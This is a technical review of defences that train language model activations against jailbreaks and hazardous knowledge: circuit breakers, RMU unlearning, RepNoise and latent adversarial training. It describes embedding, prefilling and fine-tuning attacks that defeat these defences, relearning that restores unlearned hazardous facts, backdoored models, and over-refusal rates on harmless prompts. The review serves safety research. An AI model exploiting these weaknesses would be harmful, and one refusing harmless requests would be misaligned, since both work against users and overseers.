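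In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted circuit breakers to attacks spread over several turns of conversation. After training on multi-turn data, Llama 3 8B wrongly refused an average of 34.8% of harmless prompts across four benchmarks, up from 9.4%.

Incoherent output makes attack success hard to measure. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025) tested the released Llama 3 model with attacks on its input embeddings, which require access to the weights. They tried six attack configurations on each of 41 harmful behaviours and kept the most successful one for each. Attack success was 90.2% according to the HarmBench classifier, a standard automatic judge, but 29.3% according to StrongREJECT, which grades how harmful the whole answer is. Simko and colleagues explain that the HarmBench classifier often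 reacts to a compliant opening even when the rest of the answer is meaningless.

Zou and colleagues had reported 9.6% for this type of attack. They used the HarmBench classifier but checked its judgements by hand, so the StrongREJECT figure may be the fairer comparison. Either way, the defence was weaker than it first appeared.

Incoherent output is also a problem when the model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one. A user who receives a refusal can rephrase the question, but a user who receives incoherent text can't tell what went wrong. Simko and colleagues warn that such output could itself cause harm in critical settings, and that their own method has the same weakness.

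### X-Boundary: borderline questions

X-Boundary keeps the rerouting and retain losses and adds borderline questions, such as the one about a drug's health effects. Lu and colleagues took 500 of them from a public dataset and had GPT-4o write safe, helpful answers. They put these in the retain set, and also added a separation loss,

L_sep = max(0, cos(h(refusal), h₀(borderline))),

where h(refusal) is the trained model's activation on a refusal of a harmful request, and h₀(borderline) is the original model's activation on a borderline question with its answer. Refusals stand in for harmful text because, under the combined losses, most harmful activations end up near the refusals in the retain set.

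The separation loss conflicts with the retain loss, which holds refusals at their original activations. Both losses can reach zero only if refusals and borderline answers were already perpendicular before training. Otherwise, training trades one loss off against the other. The retain loss also penalises changes in the length of refusal activations, so they cannot become perpendicular simply by growing, but the activations of harmful text have no such restriction.

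An ablation on Qwen2.5 7B separates the effects of the data from those of the loss. The last column averages three benchmarks and leaves out OR-Bench, which comes from the same source as the borderline training questions.

| Training | Multi-turn attack success (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0 | 10.3 |
| Circuit breakers, single-turn harmful data | 63.0 | 14.3 |
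| With multi-turn harmful data | 15.5 | 30.0 |
| With borderline questions in the retain set | 15.5 | 23.8 |
| With the separation loss (X-Boundary) | 17.5 | 14.0 |

Single-turn training gave little protection in multi-turn conversations, which again shows that the losses do little to constrain the model on unfamiliar text. Adding multi-turn data fixed this but doubled refusals. Adding borderline questions removed part of the increase, and the separation loss removed most of the rest.

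The repair is less complete on Llama 3. X-Boundary matched circuit breakers on the same attack, at 16.5%, and reduced the average refusal rate from 34.8% to 14.8%. But on PHTest, one of the four benchmarks, the model still refused 28.7% of harmless prompts, about twice the original rate.

Lu and colleagues also tested models trained to reason at length before answering. On a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, compliance with direct harmful requests was 55.4% before safety training, 52.8% with circuit breakers and 13.3% with X-Boundary. They suggest that reasoning models have a different representation space, but that can't be a complete explanation because X-Boundary includes the same rerouting loss. They found that X-Boundary's training converged about 18–26% faster on two non-reasoning models, so the circuit-breaker runs may have needed more steps.

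### Representation Bending

Yousefpour and colleagues replaced the cosine with a distance. Their method, Representation Bending or RepBend, minimises

L = ½‖h_s − h₀_s‖ − a‖h_u − h₀_u‖ − b·S + c·KL,

where s marks safe text and u marks unsafe text, and a, b and c are weights. S is the average cosine between pairs of activations on harmful prompts. KL measures how far the new model's word probabilities on safe text differ from the original model's.

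The second term has no minimum, so it rewards norm growth without limit. In the two-dimensional example, moving from (5, 0) to (5, 45) gives a distance of 45, and continuing to (5, 450) makes it ten times larger. That second move would lower the cosine loss by only another 0.1. Simko and colleagues point out that RepBend's distance term can diverge to negative infinity, so users have to choose carefully when to stop training.

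The S term is the mean pairwise cosine, which researchers usually compute to detect collapse. Here training increases it by design, so that all harmful prompts lead to a similar response. Adding one very large vector to every harmful activation would satisfy both the second and third terms. But the shared direction isn't completely arbitrary, because the batch used for S also includes harmful prompts with safe answers, and the first term keeps those activations near their original values.

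In Yousefpour and colleagues' tests, RepBend lowered average attack success over eight benchmarks from 60.6% to 3.2% on Mistral and from 34.0% to 3.1% on Llama 3. The circuit-breaker models they trained had rates of 19.2% and 8.6%. The RepBend models still answered 93.6% and 89.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, so the lower attack success did not come from refusing everything. However, RepBend sometimes led to gibberish, and the model relearned harmful content when they fine-tuned it on unsafe data. The method was also sensitive to the weights on the loss terms.

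The evidence on capability is mixed. Yousefpour and colleagues report an average drop of 1.2 points across eight benchmarks on Llama 3. Simko and colleagues tested the released model and found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.4% to 49.1%. GSM8K is one of the eight benchmarks, and a drop of that size would by itself lower the average by 3.3 points. Gains on other benchmarks or differences in test format could explain the discrepancy.

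### The triplet loss

Simko and colleagues limit the growth with margins. They use a triplet loss, a contrastive loss that compares two distances and stops once their difference is large enough. For a harmful input it is

max(0, d(h, h̄) − d(h, h₀) + m),

where h̄ is the average of the trained model's harmful activations in the batch and m is the margin. The loss is zero when h is closer to the average than to its own original activation by at least m. For a benign input it is

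max(0, d(h, h₀) − d(h, h̄) + m′),

which keeps h near its original and away from the harmful average. A KL term like RepBend's completes the loss.

The ideal solution for harmful text is to collapse all its activations onto one vector, far from both the original and the benign activations. Meeting the margins may require longer activation vectors, but making them longer after that brings no benefit. Simko and colleagues set m to 1,500 and used a mixture of Euclidean and cosine distance. Cosine distance cannot exceed 2, so nearly all of the 1,500 must come from Euclidean distance. If that distance is large compared with the lengths of the original activations, the new activations must be long.

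One version of the defence was also trained on hard negatives, harmful examples that are especially difficult to tell from benign ones. A small extra module perturbed the activations at a randomly chosen layer until the model gave harmful answers, and the defence then trained on the resulting activations. Hard negatives made up 30% of the harmful examples.

The table gives results on Llama 3 8B against the attacks on input embeddings:

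| Defence | Attack success, HarmBench (%) | Attack success, StrongREJECT (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100.0 | 90.2 | 75.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 90.2 | 29.3 | 75.4 |
| RepBend | 73.2 | 39.0 | 49.1 |
| Triplet loss | 65.9 | 12.2 | 74.3 |
| Triplet loss with hard negatives | 75.6 | 4.9 | 74.9 |

Across 41 behaviours, the two triplet versions had five and two successful attacks on StrongREJECT, so the benefit of hard negatives is uncertain. In the ablations, removing the term that pushes benign text away from the harmful average resulted in three successes, fewer than with the full triplet loss. The improvement over circuit breakers, which had twelve, is more convincing. On Mistral, both methods were much more vulnerable, and the triplet loss was only slightly better than circuit breakers.

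Simko and colleagues also measured how well the defences extend to unfamiliar text. They rewrote 159 harmful examples with random capital letters and in five other languages. For each example, they took the smallest movement that training caused in any version's activations and divided it by the movement for the original text. A ratio of 1 means that training moved both equally. By cosine distance, the average was 0.49 for circuit breakers, 0.64 for RepBend, 0.66 for the triplet loss and 0.70 for the triplet loss with hard negatives. Even the best of these defences had a noticeably weaker effect on some versions of the same content.

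### CIR: dot products and selective updates

Sondej and Yang address growth in a new direction most directly. Their method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), aims to make a model forget dangerous facts, so that further training cannot easily bring them back. It replaces the cosine with a dot product, applied to the outputs of the MLPs. These are the parts of each layer that process one token at a time, and they are thought to store much of a model's factual knowledge. If m is the trained model's MLP output and m₀ the original's, the loss is

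max(0, m·m₀) / average of ‖m₀‖².

Moving from (5, 0) to (5, 45) leaves the dot product at 25, so the first coordinate has to shrink to reduce the loss. An output of zero also minimises this loss, but an MLP that adds nothing to the stream does far less damage than one that adds a huge vector. Other layers could still supply the same content, since the loss covers only some MLPs. Sondej and Yang got their best results from layers 6 to 12.

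The other half of CIR changes how training updates the weights. For one token, the update to a linear layer is proportional to g aᵀ, where a is the layer's input and g is the gradient at its output. This update changes the layer's output on a different input b in proportion to a·b. Suppose a = (10, 1, 0) comes from a dangerous fact and b = (10, 0, 1) from a harmless one. Because they share a large first coordinate, a·b is 100 and a·a is 101, so the output for the harmless fact changes 99% as much as the output for the dangerous one. If we set the first coordinate of a to zero before computing the update, the output for the harmless fact does not change.

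CIR finds the common directions by computing the mean and principal components of each MLP's inputs and of the gradients at its output. It removes these directions before every update. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the inputs and 36 from the gradients. The "collapse" in the method's name therefore refers to the training signal, since the model's own activations keep these directions.

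Real facts overlap similarly. When Sondej and Yang compared weight updates in a small Llama model, unlearning that Paris is the capital of France affected the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as strongly as it affected the Paris fact itself. They argue that this overlap also makes unlearning easy to reverse, because much of the apparent forgetting is damage to general concepts, which later training on related text repairs. In 50 unlearning runs, forgetting that occurred before the loss on harmless text had risen by 0.1% survived relearning, while forgetting after that point was usually reversible. If this holds more widely, it is a problem for the circuit-breaker schedule, which begins with almost no weight on the retain set.

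The main CIR experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity. After unlearning, the model was retrained on 80% of the facts and tested on the other 20%. CIR reduced post-relearning accuracy 80 times as much as the better of two baselines (circuit breakers and gradient difference) in biology, and over 30 times as much in cybersecurity. In the cybersecurity run with circuit breakers, the retain loss abruptly undid the method's earlier gains during unlearning.

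The baselines achieved almost no lasting reduction, so a small change in their results would change these ratios a lot. Sondej and Yang also report 30 times less disruption, but this mostly reflects their stopping rules. They stopped CIR when loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1% and the baselines when it had risen by 3%. The looser limit favoured the baselines, which had reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point under the 0.1% limit.

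A smaller comparison shows which parts of CIR matter. With the circuit-breaker loss on layers 6 to 12, a disruption limit of 0.5% and no retain training, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after relearning was 57.2%. Removing the common directions lowered it to 43.7%, and then switching to the dot-product loss on MLP outputs lowered it to 37.4%. Removing the common directions accounts for about two-thirds of the total reduction. The second step changed both the form of the loss and where it applies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the dot product.

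CIR has only been shown to work for facts, whose representations are fairly rare in ordinary text. Sondej and Yang expect more difficulty with tendencies such as deception or power-seeking, whose representations may be common across many texts. Removing the common directions from the update would then remove the target as well.

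## Unlearning methods that collapse representations on purpose

Unlearning means making a trained model lose particular knowledge without retraining it from scratch. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) tries to do this by pulling the activations on all hazardous text towards one fixed vector. Complete collapse on that text is therefore its stated goal, whereas circuit breakers only allow collapse on harmful text. RMU's success depends on whether the collapse stays confined to hazardous text and whether the knowledge is gone or merely hard to reach. The evidence on both is fairly discouraging.

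### The RMU loss

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Guessing gives 25%. RMU grew out of the same work. At one chosen layer, let h be the trained model's activation and h₀ the frozen original's. The loss is

L = average of ‖h − c·u‖² on hazardous text + α × average of ‖h − h₀‖² on the retain set,

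where u is a random vector of length one, drawn once, and c sets the length of the target.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) specifies that RMU draws each entry of u between 0 and 1 before rescaling. Because no entry is negative, different draws point in similar directions, as do the positive random targets in the circuit-breaker experiments.

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) tested RMU on Zephyr-7B with c = 6.5, α = 1,200 and Wikipedia articles as the retain set. Training lasted 500 steps and changed only the chosen layer and the two before it. When the chosen layer was layer 7, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 28.8% on the biology questions and from 43.5% to 28.8% on the cybersecurity questions. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%.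 RMU is still a common baseline, although *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that a projection method had lower accuracy on hazardous questions and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU on two models.

### The length of the target

Dang and colleagues found that c has to exceed the length of the original activations. With c = 6.5, RMU worked at layers 3 to 10, where activations on hazardous text started shorter than c and grew towards it. From layer 11 onwards, these activations were already longer than c, and training neither changed their length nor made the loss on hazardous text converge.

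A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose h₀ is perpendicular to u and the trained layers only add c·u to it. The hazardous-text loss then falls from ‖h₀‖² + c² to ‖h₀‖². If h₀ has length 2, the loss falls by 91%, from 46 to 4. If h₀ has length 20, it falls by less than 10%, and reducing it further requires cancelling the original activation, which, as with circuit breakers, is probably much harder to learn than adding one fixed vector.

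Dang and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive RMU, replaces c with β‖h₀‖, so the target is always β times as long as the original activation. With β = 5, which builds fivefold norm growth into the target, the method works at most layers. At layer 7 it lowered accuracy to 23.7% on biology and 26.5% on cybersecurity, with MMLU at 55.0%. But by the same calculation, adding the target vector now removes 96% of the loss at every layer while leaving the original activation entirely in place, so a low loss does not show that anything has been erased.

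A larger c also brought the trained activations closer to the direction of u, but lowered MMLU scores. Dang and colleagues derive the closer alignment by holding the activations fixed and solving for the best c, although in training c is fixed and the activations move. A more direct explanation is that an error of a given size changes the direction of a longer vector less. If training leaves an error of length 3 perpendicular to u, the cosine with u is 0.55 for c = 2, 0.91 for c = 6.5 and 0.99 for c = 20.

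### Why the model writes nonsense

Dang and colleagues' theoretical account starts by assuming that RMU succeeds, so that every hazardous token has the activation c·u + ε, with ε a small error. Let g be the computation in the later layers, J its derivative at c·u, and W the matrix that turns the result into logits, the scores for each possible next token. Then

logits ≈ W·g(c·u) + W·J·ε.

The first term is the same for every input, so the scores hardly depend on the question. Dang and colleagues recorded the highest logit for each of 30 generated tokens on 3,260 questions. After RMU, these values were lower and more tightly clustered, which the researchers interpreted as low confidence.

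They also suggest that a larger c makes the output more random, because the variance of c·u grows with c². This is doubtful because u is drawn only once, so that variance does not describe differences between tokens. Normalisation should also make the later layers less sensitive to ε as c grows.

Collapse blocks some attacks for a similar reason. If the activation barely changes with the prompt, its gradients are close to zero and give an attacker little help in searching for a better prompt. Li and colleagues tried such a gradient-based search on two questions with Yi-34B, after unlearning with CUT, an earlier version of RMU that shifts hazardous activations instead of collapsing them. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. This protection is useful, but a flat gradient can stop the search even if the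 weights still hold the knowledge.

### Damage to neighbouring topics

The retain loss protects text that resembles the retain set, and Wikipedia articles provide little information about the boundary between hazardous and harmless biology. After CUT, Zephyr-7B kept its accuracy on college biology and college computer science but lost much of it on virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the hazardous material. Overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but an average over 57 subjects can hide large losses in a few of them. If two subjects each lost 40 points, the average would fall by only 1.4 points.

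Li and colleagues collected harmless biology and security texts for the retain set but got better results with Wikipedia, because training on closely related material risked teaching the hazardous knowledge again. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) instead attributes the loss of harmless knowledge to the perturbation, which is applied without regard to which features hazardous and harmless knowledge share.

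The choice of target vector can also affect how a model handles non-hazardous text. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one representing truth, with the possibly welcome side effect that the unlearned models scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

### Noise as the target

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, use a whole distribution as the target. Their method, RepNoise, is meant for models whose weights are public, where an attacker can fine-tune away the safety training. The loss is

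L = (loss on harmless text) − β·(loss on harmful text) + α·KL(p(h | x) ‖ N(0, I)),

where the last term measures how far the activations on harmful text x are from standard Gaussian noise.

If the representation h were Gaussian noise regardless of the input x, it would carry no information about x. But the network produces only one vector per input, so Rosati and colleagues instead compare a batch of harmful activations with a batch of Gaussian samples. An encoder could match the Gaussian while keeping every input distinguishable. LeJEPA, for example, pushes embeddings towards the same Gaussian to make them informative. The noise term therefore doesn't guarantee that information is removed, and whether it is has to be tested experimentally.

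RepNoise protected Llama 2 7B well against the attacks tested. After six fine-tuning attacks, a classifier gave the undefended model's answers average harmfulness scores of 0.47 to 0.74. With RepNoise the scores were 0.08 to 0.13, but with the noise term removed from RepNoise they were 0.26 to 0.77. MMLU fell by only one point. The early layers mattered most, and the protection disappeared when Rosati and colleagues froze the first ten during the defence.

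A linear probe was also worse at telling harmful from harmless inputs after RepNoise, and an attack did not restore its accuracy. However, this probe tests only whether the activations mark text as harmful, and its result is weak evidence of whether they still encode the text's content. Harmful and harmless text also remained separable along one main direction in the last layer. Stronger fine-tuning or a modest change of dataset defeated the defence, so its success may depend on the attacker using data like the defender's.

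### Removing one class from an image classifier

Neural collapse, in which each class of images ends up near its own direction, makes the geometry of unlearning unusually simple. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, forget a class by projecting out its direction w:

z′ = z − w(w·z)/‖w‖².

If three classes point in directions 120 degrees apart, removing one class's direction sends that class to the origin and leaves the other two pointing in opposite directions. Le and colleagues prove the general result that the remaining classes stay as evenly separated as possible.

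The simplest variant, POUR-P, applies this projection after the encoder. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 95% to zero, and accuracy on the other classes did not fall. But POUR-P leaves the encoder unchanged, so anyone with the encoder can still use the hidden knowledge. An attack that uses the encoder's features to guess which images were in the training set succeeded 56.7% of the time, the same rate as before the projection.

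POUR-D trains the encoder itself to produce the projected features, which lowered the attack's success to 51.8%. Le and colleagues compared representations with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that ignores rotation and overall scale. On the forgotten class, POUR-D's similarity to the original network was 0.23, so it had moved about as far from the original as a network retrained without that class, which scored 0.26. But POUR-D was only slightly more similar to the retrained network (0.31) than the original network was (0.26).

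Language models may not show neural collapse, and dangerous knowledge is not one class among ten, so POUR's guarantees probably do not carry over.

### Hidden or removed

Unlearning can remove knowledge from the weights or only hide it, so that the weights still hold it but the model no longer uses it. Activations alone cannot show which has happened. Li and colleagues found that linear probes on CUT models recovered the right answers only slightly more often than chance. But such a probe tests whether the model still computes the answer, which it can fail to do even if the facts remain in its weights. RMU changes three layers and leaves the others unchanged.

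Further training is a better test of whether the facts are still in the weights. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Sondej and Yang's version of this test in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks: The Minor Components in Representations Matter*. They retrained Llama 3.1 8B on 80% of the unlearned facts and tested it on the other 20%. The two sets share as little information as possible, so if the held-out facts return, the weights probably contained them all along.

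Retraining restored about 90% of the accuracy that RMU had removed on the cybersecurity questions. Accuracy was 57.6% originally, 28.7% after unlearning and 54.6% after retraining. This version of RMU also did lasting harm to general knowledge, lowering MMLU accuracy from 65.1% to 52.8%.

To find out why, Xiao and colleagues computed the principal components of the original activations on the hazardous text. A few dominant components account for most of the variance, and the many others are minor. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Retraining reversed much less of the change in the minor components. The pattern held for five other unlearning methods, including RMU.

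Their theory gives the share of the change that retraining reverses along a component with variance σ² as roughly

1 − exp(−kσ²T),

where T is the number of retraining steps and k is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along one component, it has reversed only about 2% along a component with a hundredth of the variance. Dominant directions carry patterns common to many texts, which fits Sondej and Yang's argument that retraining repairs damage to general concepts.

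The derivation assumes that the network is approximately linear and that the target vector is small compared with the dominant variation. The second assumption fits RMU poorly, since Dang and colleagues found that RMU works when the target is longer than the activations, so the case for RMU depends on the measurements.

### Unlearning in the minor components

Xiao and colleagues' remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the mean and the top few components from the activations before computing the loss. They tested it with RMU and with Sondej and Yang's dot-product loss, each with and without CIR, which filters common directions out of the weight updates. The table shows some of the cybersecurity results.

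| Method | MMLU (%) | Hazardous accuracy after unlearning (%) | After retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU with MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU with CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| Dot product with CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| Dot product with CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

MCU did almost nothing for plain RMU here, but it helped once CIR was in place. The benefit remained when Xiao and colleagues compared models that had forgotten the same amount (after retraining, 32.6% with MCU and 38.9% without). Removing 32 random directions instead of the top ones gave 37.6%, so the choice of directions matters.

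The evidence for MCU is weaker than the evidence that RMU is reversible. The cybersecurity set has only 203 questions, which leaves about 40 for the final test. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights where small changes have little effect on the loss, did better than MCU on this set when combined with the dot product and CIR (28.5%), but worse on the other two datasets.

### Can distance predict recovery?

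Retraining takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to predict from the activations whether forgotten knowledge will return. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) classify unlearning by whether retraining reverses it and whether it damages other knowledge. They made the model Yi-6B forget 100 batches of text in succession by raising its loss on them. At a moderate learning rate, accuracy on the forgotten text fell from 78.9% to 9.1% and returned to 80.0% after retraining. At a higher learning rate, accuracy fell to zero and recovered only to 2.1%, but the model had also lost all its other knowledge.

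Accuracy before retraining was a poor predictor of this difference. The average distance between old and new activations was a better one, at 11.5 in the reversible case and 133 in the irreversible one. But Xu and colleagues measure this distance in the plane of the original model's top two principal components, so a method that changed only minor components would score close to zero, even though Xiao and colleagues' results suggest its effects would last longer.

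Xu and colleagues also report one case of seemingly irreversible forgetting with limited damage, using a method that updates only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forgotten text fell to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9% after retraining, while accuracy on retained text fell from 65.5% to 55.9%. The distance was 11.8, almost the same as in the fully reversible case. This retraining used only retained text, whereas in the main experiments 10% of the forgotten text was enough to restore performance. The apparent permanence may therefore be due more to the retraining data than to the unlearning.

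Distance from the original activations is therefore not enough to judge an unlearning method. A proper test involves retraining the model, with the data and budget stated, and then measuring its accuracy on hazardous facts left out of the retraining. It also includes separate results for the harmless subjects closest to the hazardous ones. Xiao and colleagues test retraining thoroughly, but for general knowledge they report only overall MMLU and the loss on Wikipedia text, so their most durable methods may still damage subjects like virology.

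## Latent adversarial training

Circuit breakers and RMU train a model's activations towards or away from a target. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead disturbs the activations in whatever way most provokes bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well anyway. The trained models resist jailbreaks that never appeared in training, so LAT does not simply end in a trivial solution. But its loss can also fall because the activations have grown too large for the disturbance to matter, because the model refuses everything, or because the search for harmful disturbances fails. Some LAT models do refuse far too much. Nobody seems to have measured whether LAT makes a language model's activations grow.

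### The inner search and the outer step

Casper, Schulze and colleagues introduced the version of LAT that later safety work builds on. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model at one layer. If f is the part before the split and g the part after it, the model's output on an input x is g(f(x)). For a desired output y, the objective is

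min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the weights, L is an ordinary training loss, δ is the perturbation and ε is the largest length it may have.

The inner search finds δ by projected gradient descent. It moves δ a little in the direction that raises the loss, shrinks it back to length ε if it is longer, and repeats. The outer step then holds δ fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses LAT as a baseline, takes 16 inner steps with ε = 6 and then four steps on the weights.

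Casper and colleagues propose that some failures are hard to trigger with any prompt a developer would try, but easier to trigger by perturbing activations inside the network. Training against these perturbations is meant to correct such failures, not to stop an attacker who can edit activations. Their version is untargeted, so the search only makes the desired output less likely and needs no examples of bad behaviour. On image classification, text classification and text generation, it usually gave a better trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance than perturbing the inputs or word embeddings.

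The exception was a test on a Llama 2 7B model with planted trojans, which are nonsense sentences triggered by a keyword. LAT removed the trojans better than embedding perturbations did with one fine-tuning dataset, but worse with another. Under some settings, both methods strengthened the trojans.

### Searching for a specific harmful answer

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the search targeted. For each harmful request they have a harmful answer r and a refusal c. The inner search minimises

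−log P(r) − log(1 − P(c)),

and the outer step minimises the same expression with r and c swapped. The perturbation is present in both. It applies only to the tokens of the request, at four layers, each with its own bound.

These losses cover only harmful requests, so the outer step adds a loss on harmless conversations, computed without any perturbation. Llama 2 used the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the answers in these conversations, while Llama 3 used a KL term like RepBend's, which preserved the model's abilities better. Both losses compare outputs, whereas the retain loss in circuit breakers compares activations.

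The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, with attack success graded by StrongREJECT. In PAIR, another language model rewrites the request. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the answer. GCG uses gradients to find a string of tokens to add to the request.

| Training | PAIR (%) | Prefilling (%) | GCG (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 63.8 |
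| Refusal training | 14.3 | 13.5 | 3.9 | 63.9 |
| Refusal training with embedding and latent perturbations | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 61.3 |

Untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT on most attacks but much worse on prefilling and GCG. On Llama 2, targeted LAT used about 1/36 as many GPU hours as R2D2, a defence that trains on jailbreak text found by search, and did at least as well on all but one measure.

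LAT also helped with removing backdoors and with unlearning. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five backdoored models to prefer harmless answers without showing them the trigger. In one model, ordinary preference training raised the average reward for answers to prompts with the trigger from −12.9 to −8.7, and adding LAT raised it to 2.7. In unlearning, retraining on two examples reversed 74.7% of the effect on average without LAT and 59.9% with it. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) applies the same two loops to a milder problem, a model's sensitivity to how a question is phrased.

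### Longer activations

Suppose an activation has length 20 and the bound ε is 2. The perturbation is then at most 10% of the activation's length and can turn it by at most about 6 degrees. If training lengthens the activation to 200, the same perturbation is only 1% of its length and can turn it by at most about 0.6 degrees. After normalisation only the turn matters, so the perturbation has about a tenth of its former effect, even though the model has learned nothing about harmful requests.

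Lengthening the residual stream at one layer makes the later layers' contributions relatively smaller, but the model can avoid this completely by multiplying the embeddings and the output weights of every layer by ten. The stream is then ten times as long at every depth, but each layer still receives the same normalised input, and the normalisation before the final output layer removes the factor of ten. If the final output layer doesn't share its weights with the embeddings, the model computes the same function as before (apart from the effect of a tiny constant inside the normalisation), but a perturbation of fixed size is ten times weaker relative to the stream.

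Here, growth along the existing direction is enough, whereas under a cosine loss only growth in a new direction helps. The loss on harmless conversations does not penalise this growth, because the outputs are unchanged. A retain loss on activations would penalise it. Sheshadri and colleagues include such a loss when they combine LAT with RMU, but not in their jailbreak defence.

The problem may not be severe in practice, because LAT runs are short and many train only low-rank adapters. The baseline in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* uses rank-64 adapters, which cannot multiply a full weight matrix by ten, though they could lengthen a layer's output along up to 64 directions.

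Text attacks provide a better argument, because a uniformly rescaled model computes the same function as the original and is exactly as easy to jailbreak with text. Uniform rescaling therefore cannot explain the improvements in the table. Growth in the activations could still make the inner search less demanding as training goes on, leaving the model less robust than the chosen ε suggests.

### Normalised embeddings and features

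This trivial solution has been known since 2016. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, trained recurrent networks to classify text while perturbing the word embeddings. They pointed out that the network could make the perturbations insignificant by learning very long embeddings, which they called a "pathological solution". To prevent it, they replaced each embedding v with

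v̄ = (v − E[v]) / √Var[v],

where the mean and variance of each coordinate run over the vocabulary, weighted by how often each word occurs. Making every embedding ten times as long leaves v̄ unchanged. With this normalisation, the better of their two methods reduced the error rate on film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. They offer the pathological solution as a reason for the design, though, and not as something they observed.

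Later papers differed on whether to normalise embeddings. *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (2017) kept the normalisation and repeated the warning about large norms. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) dropped it for pretrained transformers and still raised BERT-base's average score on the GLUE language benchmark from 78.3 to 79.4. *DeBERTa* (2020) perturbed normalised embeddings again, but for stability, because embedding lengths vary between words. They vary more in larger models, where the normalisation also helped more.

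The bound can also be proportional to the vector's length, as in *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training* (2019). With a bound of 10%, an activation of length 200 can be perturbed by up to 20, so growth brings no lasting benefit. Training may still push activations to grow, because the outer step normally treats the perturbation δ as a constant, and for a constant δ a longer activation lowers the loss. The next inner search then uses a larger δ, which cancels the gain. Perturbing the vector after normalisation also removes the pressure to grow, because the vector's original length no longer affects the loss. In a transformer, however, this perturbs only one layer's input and not the residual stream that later layers read.

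Feature norms cause a related problem in image classifiers. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, start from the difference between two classes' scores,

‖w‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θ,

where z is the feature vector, w is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors and θ is the angle between z and w. Lengthening z cannot change which score is higher, but it lowers the loss on images the network already classifies correctly. Pang and colleagues argue that training therefore wastes effort on lengthening the features of easy images, and that the search for perturbations wastes effort on changing lengths.

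Their remedy normalises both the features and the class weights and adds a margin between the angles. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 54.0% to 59.4%, but under an attack aimed at the features, accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 52.9%. These experiments perturb pixels, and longer features do not make a pixel change smaller. The results therefore support normalisation in general but are not evidence of the trivial solution in LAT.

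### Evidence from language models

No published work seems to report the norms of a language model's activations before and after LAT, although they would be easy to measure. The closest evidence comes from Casper and colleagues, who tried scaling the perturbation bound in each coordinate with that coordinate's standard deviation across the batch. This bound would grow tenfold if all activations did. If growth had badly weakened training with the fixed bound, the scaled bound should have given better results, but they found no clear difference.

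This is weak evidence that growth was not a major problem in those runs, because adding a large vector to every activation would lengthen them all without changing the standard deviation. Casper and colleagues set the bound as a proportion of the activation norm in a separate comparison of layers, but fixed bounds, including the ε = 6 above, remain in use.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, provide some theory for perturbations of the embeddings. For a simplified linear transformer, they prove an upper limit on the error under attacks on the original inputs. Its main part is proportional to

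Σ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix and σ_min is the smallest. Suppose there are d singular values, all equal to 1, and ε = 2. The expression is then d/17. If the embeddings become ten times as long while ε stays at 2, it rises to 0.998d, almost what it would be without any adversarial training. So in this model, too, longer embeddings cancel the benefit of a fixed bound, at least as far as the guarantee goes.

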